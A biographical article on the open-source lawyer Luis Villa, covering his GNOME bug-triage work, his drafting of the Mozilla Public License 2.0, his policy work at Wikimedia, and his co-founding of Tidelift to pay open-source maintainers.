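# Luis Villa: open-source lawyer at Mozilla, Wikimedia and Tidelift

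## Who is Luis Villa, and how did a programmer become an open-source lawyer?

Luis Villa is an American programmer turned lawyer who has worked on open-source software since the late 1990s. He led the drafting of version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License and co-founded Tidelift, a company set up to pay open-source maintainers. He is now vice president of legal for product and policy at SonarSource, the code-checking company that bought Tidelift in 2024. According to UC Law SF's *Luis Villa*, he is also an adjunct professor at the San Francisco law school.

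Open-source licenses depend on copyright. Whoever writes a program (or their employer) holds the copyright in it, and in general nobody else may copy, change or share it without permission. A license grants that permission in writing. An open-source license lets anyone use, study, change and share the software for any purpose.

Open-source licenses differ in what they require in return. Permissive licenses, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright notices and license text. Copyleft licenses also require people who change the software and distribute the result to share it under the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose copyleft covers the whole program when GPL code is combined with other code. Suppose a company builds a small open-source library into a large product and sells it. If the library is under MIT, the company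 can keep its own code secret. If the library is under the GPL, the company must make the source code of the whole combined program, including its own part, available to its customers. If the company only runs the program on its own machines, neither license requires it to publish anything, because the copyleft condition depends on distribution.

A large company has many chances to get this wrong. In Intel's podcast interview *Open Source is Critical Infrastructure*, Villa said Tidelift's customers used between four and five thousand open-source packages on average. Volunteer projects have legal troubles too. They own names that others can misuse, accept code from strangers, and have no legal department to help them negotiate with corporations that do.

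In *Portrait*, an April 2008 profile by the journalist Bruce Byfield for the news site Linux.com, Villa argued for lawyers who know both sides. He said an industry worth tens of billions of dollars could not expect to avoid legal attention, so it was better to have lawyers who knew what being a volunteer was like. He also wanted to tell big corporations that open source "snarls sometimes, but it doesn't bite." By his account, the shortage of such lawyers has since eased. In a comment listed on his Opensource.com profile, *Luis Villa*, he wrote that many of the top technology lawyers now knew the basics or knew whom to ask. He said the remaining problem was often that lawyers and companies had little economic reason to seek the expertise.

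### Lego robots and a bug database

Villa double-majored in computer science and political science at Duke University, and told Byfield he had no idea the two would overlap. He first saw the Linux operating system as a freshman in 1996, on a dormitory friend's computer that looked broken because the screen showed only a small prompt in the corner. The friend could not get Linux to do anything and was about to put Windows back. Villa switched to Linux the following year with a neighbor's help. One of the last straws was a night when Microsoft's Outlook crashed ten times while he was trying to write one email to a professor.

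Villa began by testing software for Mozilla, the project that later produced the Firefox browser, because he could do it in short stretches of spare time. He also became co-maintainer of legOS, an alternative operating system for Lego's Mindstorms robots. The Mindstorms kit cost about $200 and included motors, light and touch sensors, and a large plastic brick containing a processor. Lego's own software required Windows, so Villa wrote a short guide to the free alternatives, *Lego Mindstorm with Linux Mini-HOWTO* (2000). His old project page, *LegOS*, also lists a longer manual, the book *Extreme Mindstorms*, and a course on programming under uncertainty, taught by Michael Littman, that used some of his work. LegOS was licensed under the GPL, so Villa was maintaining copyleft code years before he studied law.

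Villa was looking for a job in the fall of 2000, and some of his friends were among the first employees of Ximian, a startup working on GNOME. GNOME is a free desktop for Linux, made up of the menus, file manager and everyday programs that a user sees. Ximian hired great programmers, and Villa considered himself only a good one. But he could use Bugzilla, the database where Mozilla and then GNOME kept their bug reports, and none of his friends there could. He joined Ximian and turned down a job that looked like a fast way to get rich, at a Silicon Valley company that was bankrupt four months later.

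Villa told Byfield that he made the choice because Ximian sounded like fun. He had given another, more serious reason a year earlier, in his 2007 blog post *on the unexpected end(?) of my journey*. As a senior, he had read *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, in which the law professor Lawrence Lessig treats software as a kind of architecture that constrains markets, politics and speech much as laws do. Villa wrote that the book was "very consciously in my mind" when he chose free software over hardware.

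Villa was the "bugmaster" at Ximian and GNOME. In *Why Everyone Needs A Bugmaster*, he defined the job as reading as many bug reports as possible and continually improving the information that developers, managers and volunteers have about them. Most of the work is triage, which means checking whether each new report duplicates an earlier one, whether it is complete enough to act on, and whether a developer has already fixed the problem. Reports that pass these checks get a priority, a severity and a milestone (the release by which the fix is due), so developers can work down a short, sorted list instead of a huge, random one.

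This was a lot of work for volunteers. The basic GNOME desktop ran to about 2 million lines of code. In *Large Free Software Projects and Bugzilla*, Villa (2003) reported that the project received roughly 23,000 bug reports between January and June 26, 2002, in the run-up to GNOME 2.0. A little over 10,000 of them were about the new version. The quality team triaged or closed more than 17,000, about three quarters, and developers eventually fixed over 5,000 more. Much of the help came from "bug days", twelve-hour online meetings for new volunteers. In his *candidacy announcement* (2002) for the GNOME board that November, Villa told voters he had read nearly 15,000 reports since January, which comes to about fifty a day.

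Most of the paper is about people. Unlike developers at a company, volunteers can ignore testers or leave, so Villa's first rule was that testers must serve the developers' goals, not their own. Earning developers' trust took time. When Villa joined the team behind Evolution, Ximian's email program, he read nearly two thousand bug reports before doing anything bolder than marking duplicates. Newcomers, by contrast, read one or two reports, then declared a bug hugely important or told a developer that it "must be easy to fix." Others marked up every bug that touched a pet cause, and Villa often had to apologize for them.

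He also defended closing old bug reports in bulk without reading them, a practice for which one critic had publicly attacked GNOME. He argued that volunteers were scarce and reports plentiful, so if sorters closed a report by mistake, someone would file the bug again. He admitted that this fails when reports are rare. Evolution got few reports about first-time installation, so wrongly dismissing one could hide a serious fault for a long time.

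Villa was another weak point, because volunteers kept bringing him the hard cases even after he rewrote GNOME's definitions of priority with specific examples. In September 2002 he asked a "bug squad" of just under twenty people to take on more of the work, telling developers in *triage and bug_squad and other bugzilla minutiae* (2002) that this would require him to let go more than he might be able to. The 2003 paper suggests he was right to worry, because he had less time during the next release cycle and work stalled while people waited for his judgment. To address this, he started a written triage guide, which the volunteers rewrote and finished.

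### The GNOME board

Villa's work on bugs put him in touch with nearly everyone in the project. GNOME's contributors elected him to the board of the GNOME Foundation, the nonprofit that handles the project's money, trademarks and conferences. He won five elections according to GNOME's list, though Byfield counted four. He served from the fall of 2002 until he resigned in June 2006, and again from January 2008 to June 2009.

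Villa was a restless member of the GNOME Foundation's board. In his 2003 *Candidacy* statement, he admitted that he had accomplished less in his first term than he had expected. He also applied a lesson from his bug work, that a group that writes no code should support the people who do. In his 2004 *candidacy* message, he asked why the foundation was weaker when GNOME's software was better than ever, and proposed a smaller board. Members voted in the fall of 2005 to cut the board from eleven seats to seven. In his *candidacy statement* (2005), Villa wanted the board to oversee and delegate work, and mostly stop doing it itself.

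When he ran again in November 2007, Villa was a second-year law student. His single promise, in his *Candidacy Announcement* (2007), was to coordinate all of GNOME's legal business, and he told members not to vote for him if they thought it crazy to give that job to a student. GNOME had two sets of outside counsel, the Software Freedom Law Center and the firm Wilson Sonsini, but communicated badly with both, and Villa wanted to be the go-between. In a follow-up the same afternoon, Villa (2007) explained that registering the GNOME trademark had taken many months longer than it should have, possibly more than a year longer.

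### Novell, Berkman, Columbia

Novell, a much older and larger software company, bought Ximian in August 2003. The people at Ximian were excited at first. Villa stayed about eighteen months and shipped the Novell Linux Desktop. He gave notice in *change of affiliation* (January 2005), where he added that he expected to be at a university sometime in 2006.

His accounts of why he turned to law differ in emphasis. In 2024 he told Kate Holterhoff of the analyst firm RedMonk that Novell's legal department had struck him as stodgy and ignorant of open source, and that he had been sure he could do better. Two decades later, as a company's general counsel himself, he saw that they had been under heavy time pressure and facing technology that nobody had explained to them. "I was probably an obnoxious brat to them," he said, and he offered to buy a drink for any of them who were listening.

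He called this his origin story only "in part", and the accounts he gave closer to the time don't mention Novell's lawyers. In 2008 he told Byfield about new layers of management, how hard it was for a pure engineer to get ahead, and his growing sense that open source could not ignore legal rules because they would apply to it anyway. It helped that he lived across the street from Harvard Law School. In the 2007 blog post he credited Lessig, who had persuaded him that politicians and lawyers shape code just as code shapes the world. His interest in law predated the clashes at Novell, though they may have added some irritation.

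Villa did not rush into law school. At a Linux conference in Australia, he asked Eben Moglen whether he should go. Moglen, a Columbia law professor and longtime counsel to the Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit that publishes the GPL, told him no, because he would end up deep in debt and have to do horrible things. Villa also put himself forward for executive director of the GNOME Foundation before law school, perhaps around this time, as he recalled in *Re: Questions to the candidates* (2007).

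In September 2005 he took a job at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He described the role in a second *change of affiliation* (2005) as technical lead, consultant and occasional administrator, and the center called him "senior geek in residence". He helped run projects that had grown out of faculty research, including StopBadware, a public campaign against spyware and other deceptive programs. He told Byfield that he also had a personal aim for the year, which was to learn "whether I could stand being around lawyers all the time."

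Villa entered Columbia Law School in 2006 and spent his first summer as a law student interning at Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses. On June 29, 2007, the Free Software Foundation published version 3 of the GPL, the first revision of the open-source license in sixteen years. Villa had sat on Committee A, one of the groups that discussed the drafts. On his blog he began a guide in at least four parts, *GPL v3, the Q&A* (2007), with a haiku summary for impatient readers. He opened it by arguing that everyone who made software, proprietary or open, needed to understand the new license.

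He warned readers that he was not a lawyer, that his committee work inclined him toward the foundation's reading of the text, and that he did not speak for Red Hat. People in the field still took him seriously. An analyst at RedMonk (2007) had put off writing about the license because someone "eminently more qualified" was doing it, and *Red Hat Magazine* interviewed him about it in July.

At Columbia he also became editor-in-chief of the *Science and Technology Law Review*. In 2009, just after finishing his degree, he announced that the journal, which already put its articles online, was going open access. The Berkman Center passed on the news with congratulations in *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review going OA*.

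His first legal job was at Mozilla, where he had once tested software as a volunteer. He then joined the law firm Greenberg Traurig, where he helped defend Google against Oracle's claims over Android. His next move was to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. He announced it three months after starting, in *At the Wikimedia Foundation (for, um, three months now)* (2013). By 2017 he was practicing alone, according to the speaker biography for Stanford Law School's *14th Annual Stanford E-Commerce Best Practices Conference*.

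### Posts to 2026

| When | Organization | Post |
|---|---|---|
| By 2000 | Mozilla | Volunteer tester |
| By 2000 | legOS | Co-maintainer |
| 2000–2003 | Ximian | Quality assurance, bugmaster |
| 2002–2006 | GNOME Foundation | Board member |
| 2003–2005 | Novell | Quality assurance and management |
| 2005–2006 | Berkman Center, Harvard | Senior geek in residence |
| 2006–2009 | Columbia Law School | Student; law review editor-in-chief |
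| Summer 2007 | Red Hat | Intern |
| 2008–2009 | GNOME Foundation | Board member |
| Until early 2011 | Mozilla | Attorney |
| 2011 to early 2013 | Greenberg Traurig | Associate |
| From early 2013 | Wikimedia Foundation | Deputy general counsel, then senior director of community engagement |
| In office in 2013 | Open Source Initiative | Board member |
| 2017 | Own practice | Solo practitioner |
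| 2017–2024 | Tidelift | Co-founder and general counsel |
| By 2024 to present | Creative Commons | Board member |
| Present (2026) | SonarSource | VP Legal for Product and Policy |
| Present (2026) | UC Law SF | Adjunct professor; LexLab research fellow |
| Present (2026) | OpenET | Board member |
| Present (2026) | California Housing Defense Fund | Board member |

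## What did he change in open-source licensing?

Villa's main work in licensing is version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License (MPL), the license that covers Firefox. Mitchell Baker wrote the original in 1998, when the browser company Netscape opened its code to the public. Mozilla updated it once, to version 1.1 in 1999, and by 2010 that version had become dated.

Version 1.1 of the Mozilla Public License ran to 3,702 words, and each of Mozilla's source files opened with 35 lines of license notice. The license also included rules that hardly anyone followed. Villa wrote in *The Mozilla Public License* (2011) that, as far as his team knew, only one project had ever used the LEGAL file, which the license described for recording outsiders' legal claims. A section about the US government confused programmers and even many European lawyers.

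The bigger problem was that, on the usual reading of the GPL, MPL code could not be combined with GPL code. MPL 1.1 required MPL files to stay under the MPL, while the GPL required the whole program to be under the GPL. Mozilla got around this by offering most of its own code under three licenses at once: the MPL, the GPL and the LGPL, a milder version of the GPL meant for libraries. But as Villa explained in *MPL 2.0, copyleft, and license compatibility* (2011), anyone could improve the code and release the improvements under only one of the three, and then Mozilla could not use them. Projects that used only the MPL had no way around the problem.

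### Drafting in public

Mozilla opened the revision to the public on March 10, 2010. In the launch announcement, quoted in Linux Today's *Updating the MPL*, Mozilla promised a simpler license with no major change to the reach of its copyleft. An Opensource.com article, also titled *Updating the MPL*, noted that Mozilla was borrowing its method from the GPL version 3 revision, with a series of public drafts, a document explaining each one, and a website for comments. Villa was familiar with that method because he had sat on one of the GPL committees as a student.

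Villa was less than a year out of law school when he started as project manager for version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, and he became responsible for much of its content. Baker (2012), in *Mozilla Public License Version 2.0 Released*, recalled that she and Harvey Anderson, Mozilla's general counsel, believed his software experience and motivation would make up for his limited legal experience. Anderson had launched the project and arranged for Villa to spend most of his time on it. Heather Meeker, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, knew how companies used licenses and where they got into trouble. Gervase Markham, the only non-lawyer in the group, planned Mozilla's own switch to the new license.

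The team numbered its drafts of the Mozilla Public License 2.0 like software releases. *Announcing Version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License* (Villa, 2012) and Villa's earlier posts on the Mozilla blog give the sequence.

| Date | Draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2010 | Alpha 1 | Many sections rewritten; patents and compatibility still open |
| September 7, 2010 | Alpha 2 | Patent terms modeled on the Apache license |
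| October 21, 2010 | Alpha 3 | Optional GPL compatibility |
| December 6, 2010 | Beta 1 | Length down to 2,289 words |
| March 29, 2011 | Beta 2 | GPL compatibility becomes the default |
| August 12, 2011 | Release candidate 1 | GPL clause moved and clarified |
| November 14, 2011 | Release candidate 2 | Clearer, more consistent wording |
| January 3, 2012 | MPL 2.0 | Publication |

Mozilla's *MPL 2 Upgrade FAQ* described the new license as "about half the length" of the old one. That overstated the reduction, which was 38 percent at Beta 1.

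Villa left Mozilla for Greenberg Traurig in early 2011, between the two betas, but kept working on the license as a volunteer. That August, Baker (2011) wrote in *Release Candidate for Updated Mozilla Public License* that Villa still held "the drafting pen" and knew every piece of punctuation. The most contested change in the process, the switch to GPL compatibility by default, came out after he had left Mozilla.

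In *MPL Beta 2 released*, Villa (2011) asked the mailing list whether that switch made anyone uncomfortable and offered to reverse it. Markham was delighted and pointed out that code could now flow in one direction through all the major licenses, from MIT through Apache and the MPL to the GPL. Michael Kay, who published his own software under the MPL, called it "a really bad change." He said his users were "scared stiff" of any license that might spread to their own code, and that many of them seemed to employ lawyers who couldn't read.

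Villa answered that the GPL would apply only when someone combined MPL code with existing GPL code. A company using MPL code with proprietary code would get the same MPL as before. He agreed with Kay that "Incompatible Software", the draft's label for code that had to stay out of GPL programs, was a poor name, and the second release candidate changed it.

Villa had no good answer to Kay's other complaint. Kay wanted people to be able to mix his code with GPL code, but about 5 percent of it came from other contributors, some of them untraceable, and the draft required him to mark that old code as incompatible. Villa called this unfortunate and admitted that the compromise was imperfect, but he was trying to protect authors who had chosen the old license specifically to keep their code out of GPL programs.

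The final announcement thanked Kay, and also Eben Moglen for his advice on GPL compatibility. The Free Software Foundation and the OSI both approved the license in time for its release, which Villa believed was a first for a new license.

### How MPL 2.0 works

*Mozilla Public License 2.0* (2012), which the OSI publishes in full, applies copyleft file by file. If you change an MPL file or copy its code into a new file, the resulting file is under the MPL. A new file with no MPL code can have any license its author likes.

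As with the GPL, these duties apply only when someone distributes the software. Anyone who distributes it as a compiled program must tell recipients how to get the source code of the MPL files promptly and for no more than the cost of delivery. Mozilla's *MPL 2.0 FAQ* says that sending JavaScript to a visitor's browser counts as distribution, but sharing copies within a company or running the code on a web server does not.

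A program that combines MPL files with other files is a "Larger Work". Its maker may distribute the whole under any terms, including a proprietary license, as long as the MPL files remain available under the MPL.

Another clause covers the GPL family, called "Secondary Licenses" in the MPL. Someone who combines MPL files with code under one of those licenses may distribute the MPL files under that license as well as the MPL, and each recipient can then pass them on under either license. The person must actually be combining the files with GPL code, so preferring the GPL is not enough. They must also offer the MPL files under both licenses, which gives the original project at least one chance to adopt any improvements.

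Authors can opt out of GPL compatibility by attaching a notice that their code is "Incompatible With Secondary Licenses". Code previously available only under MPL 1.1 must carry this notice when someone moves it to version 2.0. A reader of the Linux news site LWN asked whether Mozilla had only renamed its old problem, since outsiders could still produce code it could not use. In LWN's *Comments on "Mozilla Public License 2.0 released"* (2012), Villa replied that breaking compatibility now took deliberate effort and was nearly always up to the copyright holder, whereas any recipient could do it before. He added that authors who wanted to keep their code out of GPL programs would now have to say so publicly.

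The license also covers patents, because a program can infringe someone's patent even when its author allows copying. Each contributor gives users a license to any patents it holds that its contribution would infringe, either alone or as part of the version it contributed to. The grant does not cover infringement caused by other people's later changes.

Anyone who sues claiming that MPL software infringes a patent loses the rights to that software granted by every contributor, including the right to copy it. If a large company brings such a suit against a volunteer who helped write an MPL library it uses, the company can no longer lawfully distribute the library, even if the volunteer owns no patents to countersue with. A company that only countersues keeps its rights. Villa noted that the new clause applies only to lawsuits over the MPL software itself, and he expected this limit to reassure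 some large companies.

Breaking the license ends a user's rights automatically, but they return provisionally once the user complies again. They become secure if the copyright holder sends no notice of the breach within 60 days of the user's return to compliance. A first-time offender who receives a notice can also secure them by fixing the problem within 30 days. In *The new MPL* (2012), Richard Fontana, by then a lawyer at Red Hat, recognized this two-part rule from version 3 of the GPL, which he had helped draft.

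### One program under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a photo editor made of five source files. Two are MPL files that open and save images, and the company has fixed some bugs in them. The other three contain its own secret filters.

If the company sells the editor as a closed product, it must offer buyers the source code of the two image files, including its bug fixes, under the MPL. It can keep the three filter files secret. But if a programmer copies a function from an image file into a filter file, that whole filter file comes under the MPL, and the company must offer its source code too.

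Now suppose the company adds a GPL library to the editor and sells the combined program. It must offer buyers the source code of all five files and of the library. The filter files go out under the GPL, and the image files under both the GPL and the MPL. The GPL forces the company to release its filters, which the MPL alone would let it keep secret. The developers who wrote the image files can take back the bug fixes under the MPL, but not the filters.

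If the image files carry the opt-out notice, the company can't lawfully sell this combination without the image authors' permission, even if it publishes everything.

### Too weak, or too much trouble?

Copyleft supporters have long complained that the file boundary is too easy to get around, because a company can put its valuable improvements in a new file and keep them secret. Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, criticized the license Netscape used before the MPL on similar grounds in 1998, under the heading "Not a copyleft". Fontana called criticism of the file boundary reasonable but thought the certainty was worth the drawback. Programmers can see where a file ends, whereas other weak copyleft licenses draw lines that are harder to identify and, in his view, often have the same effect in practice.

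Developers who want their code used as widely as possible have the opposite complaint, that even a small duty to share can put off a company's lawyers. Fontana suspected that some developers would find the MPL as much of an obstacle as the GPL. Mozilla answers that its license suits developers who want improvements to their own code back but make no claim on the code around it. The OSI's blog post *Mozilla Releases OSI-Approved MPLv2* welcomed the license as a "workable bridge" between the two camps, but conceded that it would not satisfy the extremists in either.

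Fontana liked MPL 2.0 but doubted that many projects outside Mozilla would adopt it. The old version had never been popular with outside developers, and people associated the name with one organization. He also thought developers were increasingly choosing between strong copyleft and none at all. Villa (2011) was more hopeful. In *Submitting MPL for Approval*, he asked the OSI to approve the new license, citing a directory that listed more than 6,000 projects using MPL 1.1, and he expected many of them to upgrade.

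Fontana was too pessimistic about outside use. MPL 2.0 now covers the LibreOffice office suite, the Brave browser, the file-sharing program Syncthing, and the software behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. The messaging library ZeroMQ adopted it more recently, in version 4.3.5. Fontana was more accurate about the general trend, since MPL 2.0 remains much less common than MIT or Apache 2.0.

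### Google against Oracle

Villa's day job at Greenberg Traurig was mostly technology licensing, much of it through Meeker. He also worked on Google's defense against Oracle, which owned the Java programming language and sued Google in 2010 over Android, the phone operating system. Google had written its own code for Android but had copied Java's programming interfaces, the names and formats that programmers use to call ready-made functions. This made it easy for people who already knew Java to write Android apps.

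The dispute mattered to open-source developers because they often write free replacements for proprietary programs, and a replacement needs the same interfaces to work with existing software. Villa advised Google in the case, according to UC Law SF. The case went to trial in 2012, while he was at the firm, and the judge ruled that copyright did not protect the interfaces. An appeals court later disagreed, and in 2021 the Supreme Court decided for Google on a different ground, holding that its copying was fair use, which US law allows without the copyright owner's permission.

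Villa left the firm in early 2013. In *At the Wikimedia Foundation (for, um, three months now)*, he wrote that the hardest thing to give up was the variety of clients and experience. He praised the firm but added that "pleasure is rarely part of the package" at large firms.

### The OSI board

Villa joined the OSI's board in April 2012, three months after the release of MPL 2.0, and served until March 2015. He also chaired its licensing committee.

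One of his projects at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was its licenses page, where many newcomers started because it was the first ordinary result in a web search for "open source licenses". In *A revised OSI "Open Source Licenses" page* (2013), he complained that it gave them only two links, one to an alphabetical list of approved licenses and one to a list by category.

Villa worked on a replacement with the OSI's mailing list through the second half of 2012. His draft said that open-source licenses "in essence" let people use, modify and redistribute software without restriction. Fontana (2012), in *proposal to revise and slightly reorganize the OSI licensing page*, objected to "in essence". The wording was loose, since copyleft licenses restrict how people redistribute software.

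Villa announced a new version of the OSI's licenses page on January 2 in *Published revised opensource.org/licenses page* (2013). The new page answered common questions, explained how the OSI had chosen the licenses it listed as popular, and made clearer that the less popular ones were also approved and usable. He called it a work in progress.

His move to Wikimedia a few weeks later left him more energy for this volunteer work, because he no longer spent all day on licensing. By May 2013 he was, by his count, on the mailing list of every group known to be revising an open-source license.

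## What did he do at Wikimedia and Tidelift?

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers behind Wikipedia and its sister sites and owns their names, but volunteers write the articles. In 2013 more than 75,000 volunteers a month contributed, in over 200 languages, and they made most of the rules about what an article should contain. The foundation's lawyers wrote the terms of use and the privacy policy, protected the trademarks, and dealt with legal trouble.

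Villa joined the Wikimedia Foundation in early 2013 as deputy to the general counsel, Geoff Brigham. In *At the Wikimedia Foundation (for, um, three months now)*, he described himself as an "internet lawyer" in the broadest sense, working with a small team and several outside firms. His work ranged from employment contracts and patents to speech disputes that made the news.

In the same post, he called himself the lawyer of the people who create Wikipedia and said it was great to always be on the community's side. Strictly, he wasn't their lawyer, because legal ethics allowed the foundation's lawyers to represent only the foundation. Elaine Wallace explained this on her Wikipedia staff page, *User:EWallace (WMF)*, where she also said they could support volunteers in ways that fitted the foundation's goals. Villa twice had to defend the foundation's position in public against editors who objected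 to it.

### What an edit history gives away

Wikipedia publicly records which account made each edit, on which page and at what minute. Volunteers write programs that aggregate these records. Many of the programs used to run on the Toolserver, which was subject to German data protection law because the Wikimedia Foundation's German chapter operated it. A program there could compile a profile of a user only with that user's consent. That rule no longer applied when the programs moved to Labs, the foundation's own servers.

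Editors then voted on whether one popular edit counter should keep asking for consent. 259 wanted to keep the rule, 195 wanted to drop it, and 26 preferred to let users opt out. In reaction to the vote, someone built the Deep User Inspector, which profiled people without giving them a chance to object. It could show the hours when a person edited on each weekday, how they had voted in Wikipedia's internal decisions, and a map of the places they had written about.

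In December 2013 almost 120 people from the German projects signed an appeal to the foundation. They argued that thousands of time stamps can reveal a great deal about a person, even though one reveals very little. Someone who never edits during school holidays is probably a pupil, a parent or a teacher. Gaps on certain holy days suggest a religion. Someone who edits during office hours could lose their job if an opponent in a Wikipedia dispute told their employer. The signers wanted the foundation to require consent for every profiling tool on its servers. They also wanted it to strip detailed user data from the downloadable copies of Wikipedia, because outsiders could build the same tools elsewhere.

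Villa politely declined in a reply published in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Handling our user data*. He wrote that programs that catch vandalism rely on public edit data, as do researchers and volunteers deciding whom to block or make an administrator. The data also lets people "fork" Wikipedia, or copy it and continue it independently, which he called an important principle of the movement. He pointed out that the foundation collected little else. Editors didn't have to give a real name, and the foundation deleted the internet addresses of logged-in editors after 90 days in all but a few cases. He also remarked that nobody had invited the foundation to explain its position while the appeal was being drafted.

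These are good reasons for keeping the raw data public, but weak reasons against requiring consent for profiles. A program that detects vandalism needs the times of an account's edits, but not a public chart of that person's week. Villa's only comments on the profiling tools were that the foundation could already remove them from Labs at its discretion and that it had suggested a clarification to the Labs terms. Five years later, the foundation filed the whole exchange as an exhibit in its lawsuit against the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency.

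Villa was one of several lawyers working on the foundation's policies in these years. Mangalick and Li, in *How Wikimedia crowdsourced its privacy program*, credit the privacy work mainly to Brigham and to Michelle Paulson, the legal director. In January 2014, Welinder and Brigham (2014) announced a new trademark policy that gave volunteers more freedom to use Wikimedia's names and logos. The foundation's consultation on a newer Creative Commons license for Wikipedia's text came after Villa left. The Signpost (2016), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reported on it that November, months after his departure.

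### The rule on paid editing

In the fall of 2013, Wikipedia's editors exposed a company called Wiki-PR, which had created, edited or maintained several thousand articles for paying clients through a network of disguised accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation ordered it to stop. But the terms of use didn't mention paid editing, so the foundation had to rely on a general ban on fraud and impersonation.

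The Wikimedia Foundation closed the gap in June 2014. Villa, Brigham and a colleague, Stephen LaPorte, signed the notice to users. The new clause, as The Register (2014) quoted it, applied to any contribution for which a person received or expected "compensation". That person had to name their employer, client and affiliation on their user page, on a talk page or in the short summary that goes with each edit. The clause did not forbid paid editing, but volunteers on each site could still ban it or agree on a different disclosure rule.

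Some editors thought the clause covered far too many people. *With paid advocacy in its sights, the Wikimedia Foundation amends their terms* (The ed17, 2014), a report for the Signpost, cites Andy Mabbett, who wrote that someone paid to teach newcomers how to edit would now have to declare fixing a formatting mistake during a class. The same would apply, in his view, to a trainer whose only pay was a free lunch and to someone given a guidebook at a volunteer editing event.

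Villa answered that the foundation didn't want to punish honest mistakes and expected most users to do the right thing. He added that in general terms of use "we can't lay out every potential case ahead of time." He didn't dispute Mabbett's reading of the text. Trainers who accepted free sandwiches were safe because the foundation didn't want to pursue them. The ed17 concluded roughly the same, that the lawyers had a broad rule and would use it selectively, against companies like Wiki-PR.

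Editors at Wikimedia Commons, the foundation's library of free images, began voting almost at once to exempt their site from compulsory disclosure. Professional photographers donate excellent pictures there, and an image doesn't have to be neutral in the way an encyclopedia article does. A supporter of the rule noted in the comments under the article that 1,103 of 1,389 participants in a month-long consultation had backed it. Another editor doubted that these voters represented all of Wikimedia's communities and thought the change was made for the English Wikipedia.

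Another editor welcomed the 2014 rule but complained that it informed the wrong people. The disclosures appear on pages that other editors check but ordinary readers almost never open, so a reader could still finish an article without learning that its subject had paid for it. A German court had already found, in a case about a company that edited an article on its own market, that a note on the talk page did not count as telling the reader.

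### A year in community engagement

In early 2015 Villa left the legal team to become senior director of community engagement. The foundation created the department when Anasuya Sengupta, a senior manager, was about to leave. The department handled the foundation's relationship with its volunteers, including the grants it gave them. Siko Bouterse, newly promoted to director of community resources, ran the grants.

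Relations with the volunteers were bad. The previous summer the foundation had introduced a new image viewer. When a volunteer administrator switched it off in line with a community decision, a staff member switched it back on and threatened to take away his powers. The foundation then added a software lock called "superprotect", which let it allow only its employees to change a page. Nearly 1,000 people signed a letter of protest and got no reply. The lock stayed in place until November 2015.

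By then the staff were unhappy as well. In *Lila Tretikov announced as Executive Director*, a detailed timeline of the period, White traces much of the anger to a project called the Knowledge Engine. The Knight Foundation, a US charity, had granted $250,000 for it, and the grant papers described a "Search Engine by Wikipedia". But Tretikov, the executive director since June 2014, told her staff that it was not a search engine. In a survey that 93 percent of employees answered, only 10 percent had confidence in the senior leadership, and 7 percent thought it kept people informed.

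Tretikov announced on February 8, 2016, that Villa was leaving, according to The Signpost's *Harassment survey 2015; Luis Villa to leave WMF; knowledge engine background* (2016). Bouterse left around the same time, and wrote in her farewell email that she could better represent values such as transparency and integrity as a volunteer. Later that month, The Signpost (2016) described both departures as resignations and thought they had helped push other employees to contradict Tretikov openly.

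In an email to the public mailing list, Marc Pelletier, a former operations engineer, told Tretikov it was shameful even to suggest that people like "Siko, Luis, and Anna" had left for any reason other than her leadership. His explanation fits the timing and the survey, but he was furious and speaking for other people, and Villa may have had reasons of his own. Tretikov announced her resignation before the end of the month.

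### Paying for the dull parts

Villa went into solo practice. His clients included Fortune 100 companies, small startups and nonprofits, according to his speaker biography for Stanford Law School. In 2017 he co-founded Tidelift with Donald Fischer, Havoc Pennington and Jeremy Katz, and became its general counsel. Pennington had been a well-known GNOME developer when Villa was bugmaster.

Villa liked to compare open source with roads and airports, an analogy he traced to Nadia Eghbal's report *Roads and Bridges*. He told Intel in 2024 that a modern economy can't run without any of them, and that governments have elaborate ways of paying for highways. Such systems are clumsy, he said, and as a Californian he gave the electrical grid as an example. But open source had very little public money and no system for finding the places that needed it. He said that if someone had told him 25 years earlier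 that open source would take over the world economy, he would have assumed that the same people had also worked out how to pay everybody.

Villa called maintainers "the least depressed working class in history", since anyone good enough to maintain an important package can usually find a well-paid job. But they then have to do maintenance in the evenings, and the requests keep growing. Each request looks small to the company making it. Villa gave the example of a maintainer with 150 projects who hears that he must now turn on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in) for all of them, and quits.

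Tidelift tried to make the companies pay for those requests. Its customers were large businesses. It measured which open-source packages their software used, then looked for the packages' maintainers. It offered the maintainers money for extra work that big companies value and few people would do for fun, such as supplying better metadata about the package, naming a contact for security problems, or providing a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a program. With such a list, a company that hears of a flaw in a component can quickly find out whether it is affected. Tidelift didn't ask maintainers to change what they were building, because the customers were already using it and evidently liked it.

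Tidelift called the maintainers it worked with "lifters". Villa wrote a post on the developer site DEV Community titled *Tidelift can help with legal support for lifters*.

Villa had a strong example in the early 2024 attack on XZ, a small compression program found on most Linux systems. One tired volunteer had maintained XZ for years. A stranger offered to help, earned his trust, became a co-maintainer, and hid a back door in the code. A Microsoft programmer noticed it by luck, before it had reached most computers. Villa said nobody should blame the volunteer, who had never signed up to be part of anyone's supply chain.

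### What money doesn't fix

Many maintainers dislike the phrase "supply chain" because suppliers have contracts and get paid, whereas maintainers release their software as is under open-source licenses and promise nothing. Villa understood the objection, but thought maintainers were part of the chain whether they liked it or not, because companies had built on their work. He concluded, mostly addressing those companies, that if they wanted to treat maintainers as suppliers, they should start paying them as suppliers.

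Villa told Intel that he had read Marx, but that Tidelift used "good old-fashioned capitalism" because maintainers need health insurance, food and, above all, time. He said money was "not the entire solution" but that it helped.

Because Tidelift started from what its customers used, a valuable program that no large company ran was unlikely to get much help from it. Villa named others trying different methods, including Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which gives public grants, and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations.

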